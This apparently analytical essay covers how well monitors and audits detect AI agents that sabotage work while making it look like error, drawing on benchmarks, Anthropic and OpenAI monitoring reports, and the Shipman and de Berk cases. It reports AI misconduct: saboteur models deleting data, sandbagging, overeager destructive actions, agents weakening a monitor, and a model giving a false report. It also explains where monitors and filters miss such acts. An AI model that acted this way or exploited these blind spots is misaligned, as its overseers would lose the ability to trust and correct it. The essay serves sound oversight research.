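Within IRIS, the newer model mostly acted like a stricter threshold, producing fewer warnings but also fewer finds. The same model did far better on both counts in Codex, which can search a project freely. Upgrading a monitor's model may therefore help little if the monitor's fixed procedure still keeps the model from looking where it needs to.

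The team also ran the tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects and modules, where nobody knew which flaws existed. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 35 seemed to be real flaws. Claude Code gave 131, of which 28 seemed real. But Codex judged which warnings were real, including its own. People checked 621 of its verdicts on the various tools' warnings and agreed with 94%, but an agent that misreads code when it raises a warning may misread it again when checking. More importantly, nobody can calculate a detection rate for these projects, because nobody knows how many flaws every tool missed.

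### Ten reviewers with the same mistake

A company could have several monitors check the same action, but this helps much less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a security researcher's month of using AI agents to look for defects in widely used software. In one campaign, which used more than 80 agents on the encryption library OpenSSL, ten dedicated reviewers all agreed that the library had a flaw that would help attackers decrypt messages. Another agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all made the same wrong assumption about what the program does with an altered message.

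Agarwal cites research in which two language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and more capable models made more similar errors. Agreement among reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, ten reviewers who each endorsed false reports 26% of the time would all endorse the same false report about once in 700,000 cases, so their unanimity would be overwhelming evidence that a report was true.

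The bell-curve model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose k equally good monitors score the same action, and the random parts of any two scores have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the scores gives

combined d' = d' × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Ten monitors more than triple d' if their errors are independent, but raise it by only 25% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, no number of monitors can raise d' by more than 29%, so adding a tenth monitor of the same kind helps much less than running one test.

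Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. Agarwal's agents did this with a flaw in an image-processing library because they thought that only an implausibly large file could trigger it. Another agent, with a different assignment, later found that a small file could trigger it too. These cases show that unanimous agents can be wrong, but not how often. They come from one person's work, and Agarwal did not compare the full method with simpler versions.

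People can often check a disputed bug by running the program, but no such test shows why an agent wrote it.

### Harmless steps and a realistic base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can recognize a bad aim before the agent does anything openly wrong. It contains 1,000 sequences of five to ten steps, in pairs that share a task. One sequence in each pair is ethical, and the other leads to an openly unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before that act. In one example about university admissions, an agent publishes criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is defensible on its own, but the agent is preparing to favor applicants chosen in advance.

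The benchmark's main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. Half of the sequences are unethical, which makes high precision easy to achieve. So the researchers also calculated precision for a base rate of 8%, and the ranking changed completely.

| Monitor | F1 | Rank by F1 | Unethical sequences missed | Precision at 8% | Rank by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
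| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 1 | 14% | 35% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 2 | 31% | 100% | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.80 | 3 | 27% | 89% | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 4 | 32% | 45% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.63 | 5 | 45% | 83% | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.59 | 6 | 52% | 88% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.46 | 7 | 62% | 90% | 2 |

Gemma fell from first place to last, while gpt-oss rose from last to second. These figures imply that Gemma flagged about 14% of the ethical sequences and gpt-oss about 0.4%. Gemma's false alarms have little effect on its score when half of the sequences are unethical, but they outnumber its correct flags when only 8% are.

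The 8% base rate is a stand-in, taken from estimates of how often people send chatbots malicious requests. At the 0.1% used in the earlier examples, precision would be about 0.6% for Gemma and 9% for gpt-oss. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the 500 or so ethical sequences, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would make its precision about 10%. A test with a few hundred honest cases can't show that a monitor is precise enough for a very low base rate.

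When another model rated each step on its own, the steps of the unethical sequences looked almost as innocent as those of the ethical ones. The unethical steps were about twice as strongly connected to the hidden aim, so the evidence was mainly in how the steps fitted together. When the researchers examined the written reasoning of Qwen models that had missed unethical sequences, they found that most of the mistakes came from trusting anything that looked like an official procedure or from judging steps one at a time, as a per-action threshold does by design.

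Monitors also needed most of the sequence. When Gemma saw only the first 40% of the steps, its average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.26. People who saw all the steps before the unethical act averaged 0.91, excluding annotators who scored below 0.3.

*PreAct-Bench* is only a rough guide to judging intent in real work. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, and the team used language models to remove wording that gave the aim away. Its unethical agents also follow a coherent plan, so a monitor can try to infer where the steps lead. A series of planted bugs that look like accidents may not show any such plan.

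### Audits of saboteurs and planted quirks

Anthropic's alignment audits judge a whole model instead of a single action. The company has tested its methods on models that its researchers deliberately gave bad aims or odd habits, and its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists four such exercises.

| Models under audit | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a concealed bad trait | People | Found the trait and its cause |
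| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ten different quirks | Automated agent | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Automated agent, then a brief human review | Rated all four below the comparison models |
| Three saboteurs and two benign models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A person with an automated agent | Identified all five |

In the last exercise, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks with these three models and two benign ones. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He put the probability of sabotage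 above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Before the audit, the researchers scored the models' work in two ways. One automated grader looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it flagged some of the benign models' work too. The other counted only clear signs, such as a statement of intent or destructive acts that no mistake could explain. It caught the saboteurs some of the time and never flagged the benign models. Bowman's success depended on this clearer kind of evidence.

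The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it summarized and averaged the results. As an invented example, suppose that 2,100 transcripts have an average suspicion score of 2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and that ten of them contain blatant sabotage and score 9. Those ten raise the average by 0.03, which is less than the 0.04 that the average typically varies by chance. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

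The choice of baseline also mattered. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three saboteurs stood out against that model, but the benign models would have looked suspicious by the same comparison. The averages of two saboteurs did not clearly differ from those of the benign models. Similarly, the human review found concerning behavior in the four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models.

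These samples are very small. If auditors caught only 37% of such saboteurs on average, they would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The two cleared models are even weaker evidence about the rate of false accusations. Finding seven of ten quirks is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a larger test set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from flattery to secret political loyalties.

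The quirk exercise bears most directly on sabotage that looks like error. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the automated agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel but missed three quirks. One was passive sandbagging of research, which Anthropic says could pass for ordinary weakness. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, another agent, which builds tests for suspected behaviors, also had trouble with research sandbagging. The theory predicts this failure, though one missed quirk doesn't establish a detection rate.

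Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage of this kind to be much harder to detect. Auditors might have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks, and the researchers have not seen their automated agents do this effectively. An audit of the same size would also be too small to reveal a slight rise in the error rate. Even if each of 2,100 transcripts contained one task the auditor could check perfectly, and the honest error rate were known to be exactly 5%, the audit could reliably detect only a rise to about 7.2%.

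The models in these exercises are also older and mostly weaker than the ones companies now rely on. In February, Anthropic said it had not fully repeated the earlier exercises with its newest auditing tools or its most capable models, which would be the most likely to escape detection. The Haiku exercise was the only one in which researchers worked extensively to make the bad trait hard to discover.

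Even a good auditor can't always resolve a suspicion. One of the benign models, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for other clear examples of sabotage by this model and found none, so he remained unsure. He could check the answer when the exercise ended, but reviewers in the AISI tests and Gram were judging behavior that nobody had planted, so they had to decide for themselves whether a suspicious run was sabotage or a misunderstanding.

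## What monitors of deployed AI agents report

AI companies already monitor agents that do real work, and some have published how often their monitors raise alarms. These figures are informative about plainly dangerous conduct, but much less so about sabotage that looks like a mistake. Anthropic's estimate of how much its monitors detect is high but excludes strategic sandbagging, and OpenAI can't yet confidently measure what its monitor misses.

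### A threshold on single actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative: a classifier, built on another Claude model, that checks actions and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands, but it classifies each action separately.

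The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary sessions, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases of what it calls overeager behavior, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) and it starts deleting branches on a shared server.

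| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage's written reasoning apparently improves the ranking of actions as well as cutting false alarms. In the bell-curve model, the first stage has a separation (d') of 2.9 for overeager actions, so a stricter threshold on its scores would catch only about 59% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, whereas the two stages together catch 83%.

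The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate is based on far more data. It is low, but agents take many actions. In 1,000 honest actions that reach the classifier, auto mode should wrongly block about four, and the chance of at least one false block is 98%.

This is acceptable in auto mode because a false block does little harm. The agent learns why the classifier refused and usually finds another way to do the task. A session goes back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and at a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 honest checked actions to reach 20. The threshold for blocking an action can therefore be much lower than the threshold for accusing the agent.

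The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge the classifier by how often it blocks actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, have at least one blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if Gusto's false-positive rate is also 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure in sessions with 26 checked actions each.

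In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

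These misses concern what the user allowed, which is easier to judge than what the agent intended because the user's words are in the record. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. This also removes text in which the agent might reveal a bad motive, and Anthropic leaves the search for such motives to other monitors.

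Auto mode doesn't apply this threshold to a subtle bug in an ordinary project edit. It allows such edits without consulting the classifier because users can review and undo them in the project's version history. The classifier would not have scored Thursday's evaluation script when the agent wrote it. It would have checked the command that ran the script, but its rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and bypassing review. A script that silently drops long answers does none of these things, so a stricter setting wouldn't catch it either.

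### What people catch when they approve every step

The older arrangement, in which a person approves each step, did much worse than the classifier in a test Anthropic commissioned while preparing to make auto mode the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

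| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to catch.

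The testers also got worse as requests accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Operators in power stations and paper mills stop trusting a device that is usually wrong, and people who approve commands seem to react similarly to requests that are usually harmless. In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

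A strict threshold may not fully explain the 3% rejection rate. If the testers also rejected 3% of harmless requests, their d', which measures how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones, was only about 0.8. A looser threshold would then have meant rejecting much ordinary work. This estimate combines figures from testers and real users, and real users may reject requests for reasons unrelated to danger.

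The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so the 13.6% may be too low for an engineer protecting a live system. But Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred one of the two.

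People do pay attention to some kinds of request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan arrives once, when the user has to think about the task anyway, whereas commands arrive repeatedly and look much alike.

### Why obvious dangers are the easy case

The commands in this study were obviously dangerous, so, as with the copied password file, recognizing what a command does is almost enough to judge it. The testers failed because they weren't looking closely, and a classifier can fix that because it isn't subject to fatigue.

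A reviewer who looks closely at work with a planted bug still has to find the error and then explain it. In Anthropic's own tests, detection seems to get harder as the verdict depends more on context. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the invented leaks, where the act itself is the offense, and 17% of the overeager actions, where the verdict depends on what the user wanted. The first figure has a 95% interval of about 4% to 7%, so the difference is probably real. Neither test required the classifier to decide whether faulty work was deliberate, so its 89% figure doesn't measure how well it would do that.

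### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic also monitors much of its internal agent traffic after the fact, which gives a monitor more time and context than auto mode has. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives flag rates for two monitors. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and flagged 1.2% of the traffic it monitored. The other also reads the material the agent was responding to. An early version of it flagged 0.3%, which rose to 1% after Anthropic let the monitor reason before answering.

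A second stage then discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags. With a 1% flag rate, this filter leaves one exchange in 2,000 for review. If people read 50 records a week, they could review all the remaining flags from only 100,000 exchanges a week. Above that volume, the automated tool that summarizes and ranks the flagged records largely determines what they see.

Anthropic's best guess is that the monitors detect a high share of most kinds of misconduct by coding agents, "with the exception of strategic sandbagging". The evidence for the high share comes from misconduct produced for testing. For instance, the first monitor flagged all three saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained, and 72% of individual pieces of reasoning that a model wrote while playing a misaligned character. Anthropic gives no detection rate for sandbagging.

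Two incidents show how a filter can miss a real problem that looks like a mistake. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and Anthropic judged both deletions inadvertent. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second-stage filter didn't pass them on to researchers, probably because it prioritizes the most dangerous pathways. Removing apparent accidents is sensible if the filter is meant to find catastrophic sabotage among thousands of flags, but it also removes any sabotage that looks like an accident.

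According to the newer figures in the August risk report, people still read about 50 records a week, but the filter had become much stricter. Mowshowitz writes that it reduced false positives about 185-fold and lost most of the true positives in two of the test sets. Suppose it keeps 40% of the true positives. A record that passes the filter then has a likelihood ratio 74 times as high as before (185 × 0.4), so the few records that people read are much more likely to be worth reading. Repeated misconduct would probably still come to light, since with five independent attempts there would be a 92% chance that at least one gets through the filter.

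Mowshowitz thinks the losses are probably tolerable if they are random, but worries that they follow a pattern. The deleted jobs suggest one possible pattern, which is that the filter tends to discard whatever looks accidental. If so, a hundred planted bugs may be no more likely to be caught than one.

Low monitoring coverage also limits pooling. The prompt-reading monitor sampled 25% of potentially harmful actions from the common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled less often. At a 0.2% sampling rate, an agent would take 4.8 million actions before Anthropic had checked the 9,600 needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%. Anthropic's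 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

Searching a huge record is feasible when investigators know what they are looking for. In September, Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that agents had reached the internet during tests. A first scan for things like web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. The search worked despite how rare the incidents were because internet access leaves a trace that a simple program can look for and a reviewer can confirm, whereas a deliberate bug leaves the same trace as an accidental one.

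### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI's monitor reads the whole record of a coding session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because employees were deliberately testing the system. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

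The absence of top-level alerts is good evidence against blatant scheming. How strong the evidence is against subtler conduct depends on the detection rate. If the monitor catches half of all schemers' runs and rates them correctly, there were probably no more than four such runs in the five months, since five would have had a 97% chance of producing an alert. If it catches one in 1,000, there could have been 3,000. The tens of millions of honest runs don't help determine which detection rate is right. Even if the monitor noticed a planted bug, it would probably not rate it at the top level, because the bug on its own looks like poor work.

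OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported independently, along with others they hadn't reported. But employees have no reason to report a bug that looks like an ordinary mistake. The monitor also made no errors in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

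Developers can also use flags to compare models. In September, OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't need to know the detection rate to make this comparison, as long as the rate is the same for both models. But the number of flags would also fall if the newer model's misconduct were harder to recognize.

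So far OpenAI has mostly found agents that try too hard to finish a task and work around restrictions to do it. In one case the company traced the behavior partly to its own instructions, and rewording them made similar incidents less frequent. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" in October for why its agents had weakened an internal monitor during two coding tasks, but that it planned stricter safety requirements.

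### Fixing the problem whatever its cause

That response suggests that a company may not need to settle intent if it can stop or repair the damage without knowing why the agent caused it. The engineers behind auto mode take this view. They list four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of its own. In all four cases, they write, "the defense is to block the action".

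This reply is strong when the error is visible and someone can prevent or reverse it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked for permission to read billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode stopped it. Nobody had to decide whether the agent was careless, because no reason for the request could have made the broader role necessary. Anthropic also runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code, such as a check that two machines that shouldn't exchange traffic can't. A change that fails the test must be sent back, regardless of who wrote it or why.

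The August report describes another mass deletion of computing jobs, this time by an agent running outside Anthropic's monitoring. People found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from running without permission checks. Those controls are equally useful if Anthropic is wrong about the motive, so adding them made sense even without that evidence.

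Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's threat model supports the same approach. The August misalignment assessment leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, but he argues that most of the harm from recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental. A company that excludes accidents from its risk assessment has to judge intent before it knows whether an incident counts. If it assessed the damage first, it could judge intent later.

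The company still has to consider whether the agent intended harm, because a repair leaves the agent in place. When auto mode blocks the theft of a password file, the attempt may be the strongest evidence of sabotage the company will ever get. If the agent simply receives a refusal and carries on, and nobody reads the record, the company has prevented one theft but learned nothing about the agent's other work. Blocking takes little effort and should come first, but someone who can investigate the attempt still needs to see the record.

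### Errors nobody notices

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows that a serious error in a company's own systems can go unnoticed for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting kept Anthropic's safety classifiers from running on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access. The same setting switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so the error also removed the signs that might have revealed it. Nothing suggests sabotage, but the error lasted eleven months at a company that was looking for dangerous use, which is a reason to doubt that people would quickly notice a flaw in an ordinary research script.

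Thursday's bug would be even less conspicuous than the deleted jobs, because deleting jobs angers colleagues, while an evaluation script that drops the worst answers produces a good result. The April assessment lists common mistakes that Anthropic's staff know to expect from Mythos Preview, including simple errors that make a safety measure look less promising than it is. A saboteur of safety research would want that outcome. Knowing about these mistakes gives staff a reason to check such results, but it also means they would have little cause for suspicion when they found such an error.

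Even diligent repair leaves some bugs in place. Suppose honest agents leave bugs in 5% of scripts and reviewers find and fix 60% of them, so that 2% of scripts stay faulty. If a saboteur plants bugs in another 5% of scripts and they are equally easy to find, 4% stay faulty. If reviewers find only 30% of the planted bugs, 5.5% stay faulty. Repair removes a good part of the sabotage in both cases, but two or nearly three times as many scripts stay faulty as would with an honest agent, and nobody knows that they are faulty.

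Anthropic's checks are also uneven. In April, people reviewed the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Research code also entered the shared codebase less consistently, so the automatic review of code changes covered less of it. Safety experiments probably include a good deal of such code. Mowshowitz takes the August report to imply that people no longer do most internal code reviews.

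### Poor ideas and withheld effort

When an agent carries out an unpromising experiment perfectly, a reviewer has no faulty line to correct. In April, Anthropic wrote that it expected monitoring to work less well on suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results than on other parts of research.

People can reject a bad plan, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users often do. But to recognize a bad plan, they need a better idea to compare it with. In research, most honest ideas fail too, so one failure is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose 20% of an honest agent's ideas succeed and a saboteur lowers its own rate to 10%. Even if the company knew the honest rate exactly, it would need to try about 260 ideas to have a 90% chance of catching the saboteur and only a 0.1% chance of accusing an honest agent, the same standard used earlier. Many research groups don't try that many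 ideas in a year.

An agent that withholds effort and takes six days over a five-day task has likewise done nothing that a classifier could block. If honest completion times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, a slowdown of 20% has a d' of only about 0.26. The company could give the job to another model or a person, but first it would have to realize that the work could have gone faster.

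Training can partly address the problem, whatever the model's motive. Anthropic trains its models on many coding and machine-learning tasks whose results a program can check, and rewards good performance. This discourages a model from holding back on such tasks, and Anthropic thinks the effect probably carries over somewhat to experimental safety research. But it doesn't train its models directly for performance on safety-specific tasks, and it rates this protection as weak.

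The remaining protection is a person who knows the work well enough to notice when it falls short of what they expected. Anthropic's April estimate of how far sandbagging could delay or mislead a project applies only to projects that are at least one staff member's main priority. On a side project that nobody follows closely, a run of weak ideas and slow experiments would most likely lead people to conclude that the approach didn't work.

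## Two medical cases in which only the pattern could incriminate

Old and sick people die naturally under medical care, so a doctor who kills a patient may leave nothing that looks like a crime. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed patients for more than two decades before anyone stopped him. Examining his patients' deaths together, rather than one at a time, could have exposed him years earlier. Careless use of the same method helped convict Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who went to prison largely because deaths and collapses clustered on her shifts. A later court acquitted her.

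### Shipman's patients

In January 1986, Shipman visited an 81-year-old woman who had her usual winter chest trouble. Relatives who called at tea-time saw her lying dead on the sofa. Sixteen years later, a public inquiry concluded that he had almost certainly killed her with an injection of diamorphine (medical heroin). *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) lists her as the 65th of the 260 confirmed or probable victims then known. According to The National Archives, the inquiry's final estimate was that he killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998.

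Her death alone was hardly evidence of anything, but the total number of deaths among Shipman's patients was evidence against him. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his practice with the number expected based on other local doctors. Among patients aged 65 or over, Baker found 224 more than expected. A year later, after examining the deaths individually, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in that age group.

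Linda Reynolds, a doctor across the street, had noticed the excess without any statistics. In March 1998, she told the coroner that Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months, while her own practice, with about three times as many patients, had only 14 deaths. If the two practices had similar patients and the same death rate, Shipman would have 16 or more of those 30 deaths by chance about once in 1,200 times.

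The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) describes how the investigation failed to use this evidence. The detective did not understand why the death rates mattered, and nobody mentioned them to Alan Banks, the health authority doctor who reviewed the patients' records. Of the first 14 patients, 13 were women, 12 had died at home, and ten had died with Shipman present around the time of death. Banks knew and respected Shipman, and found an innocent explanation for anything odd. Because not every death had every suspicious feature, he concluded that there was no pattern. The police closed the case in April, and Shipman killed three more people.

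The police could have settled the question with a single autopsy. When Reynolds raised the alarm, the bodies of two of Shipman's victims were still at the funeral directors', and the Shipman Inquiry concluded that toxicology would have found morphine. His crude forgery of his last victim's will eventually exposed him. The pattern of deaths gave investigators a reason to look, but the proof came from other evidence, and a planted bug that looks exactly like an accident leaves nothing comparable to the morphine.

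### An alarm line for 1,009 doctors

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a version of Wald's test to Shipman's record, adjusting for his patients' risk of dying. The test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with. By the end of 1985, 64 of his 260 victims were already dead, and by 1997 he was a year from arrest. The earlier alarm was also only a theoretical possibility, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time.

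The inquiry asked Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London whether such monitoring could work in practice. They ran CUSUM charts, which accumulate excess deaths from year to year, on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999. *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm line when the team set the charts to detect a rise of two standard deviations in the death rate. Shipman and 11 others crossed it when the charts were set for four. If the other doctors were innocent, the false-positive rates were 3.2% and 1.1%. Among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, those rates would produce about 860 and 295 false alarms over seven years.

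Both counts would have been much higher if the team had assumed that honest doctors' death rates differ only by chance. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, partly because some doctors care for many more dying people. The team therefore widened the range it treated as normal, which statisticians call adjusting for overdispersion.

In an invented example, each of 1,009 honest doctors would average 20 deaths a year if their patients were equally ill. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 deaths. If the doctors' true rates also vary by 30%, or six deaths, the standard deviation rises to √(20 + 6²), or about 7.5. An alarm line three standard deviations above the average would flag about 37 honest doctors in a year if it allowed only for chance, but one or two if it allowed for chance and the variation in true rates.

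The adjustment also makes a killer harder to detect. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that Shipman had about ten excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, 1.7 standard deviations above normal on the adjusted scale. One standard deviation was therefore about six deaths a year. By the averaging rule used earlier for AI agents, it would take about seven years to detect a doctor who killed ten patients a year, and about 75 years to detect one who killed three.

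The adjustment has to come from data about the doctors themselves or others like them. Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, took the same general approach to 169 hospital trusts, estimating the extra variation from the data. This works only if the unusual cases are rare, as with Efron's remedy for gene data.

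### What happened to the other doctors

Five of the 11 other doctors worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined one year of each doctor's work. Their patients died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local average rate for patients of the same age and sex. The rate rose almost in step with the share of deaths that occurred in nursing homes, so the rates were probably high because these doctors had many nursing-home patients.

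Two experienced doctors also read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. But in 39 cases, neither reviewer was sure that they would have issued a death certificate. The recorded final illness fit the certified cause of death in only three of those cases, compared with 102 of the other 114. The difference stopped looking suspicious when the team found that the notes for the 39 patients were much less complete.

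The investigation was costly and didn't entirely settle the matter. Billett and colleagues point out that blaming a high death rate on nursing homes assumes that someone knows how many deaths to expect there. A company that blames an agent's bugs on hard tasks makes a similar assumption about how many bugs to expect from those tasks.

### The case against Lucia de Berk

There had been gossip about De Berk at her hospital for months when a child in her care died suddenly. Officials declared the death suspicious and searched for others. The court's statistical expert, Henk Elffers, later used the figures below, as given in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010). An incident was roughly a case in which a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not they survived.

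| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

Elffers assumed that incidents were equally likely on every shift in a ward, whichever nurse was present. For each ward, he calculated the chance that an innocent nurse would be on shift for at least as many incidents as de Berk was. He multiplied the result for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the cluster there had drawn attention to her. He then multiplied the three results and got 1 in 342 million.

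The last multiplication was a mistake, as Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*. If a nurse has an ordinary record, the chance of meeting at least as many incidents as she did on any one ward is about one in two. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in 8 after three wards and less than one in a million after 20, so she would look guiltier with every ward she worked on. R. A. Fisher's standard method of combining such probabilities turns Elffers' figure into about 1 in 1.6 million.

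The data had a more serious fault. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) reports that investigators counted events as incidents when they happened on de Berk's shifts and discarded others that happened on someone else's. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts explicitly said they called certain incidents suspicious because she was present. The table then seemed to confirm a suspicion that had already influenced which incidents it included.

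The result was very sensitive to such errors. At the children's hospital, the table shows no incidents on the 887 shifts de Berk didn't work. If the table is correct, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 9 million. If investigators had overlooked incidents on just eight of those shifts, it would be about 1 in 1,900.

Elffers also ignored differences between nurses. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, and a cautious nurse will probably call more often and so record more incidents. Some nurses also work more of the shifts on which patients tend to die. Nobody had measured how much nurses really vary. Gill and colleagues assumed that the underlying rate varies from nurse to nurse with a standard deviation as large as the average. With that much variation, which they call modest, one nurse has at least twice the other's rate in two of every three pairs. An average nurse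 would have had 3.1 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts, and they found a 1 in 49 chance of 14 or more. With half as much variation, the chance would be about 1 in 720, and with none, about 1 in 180,000.

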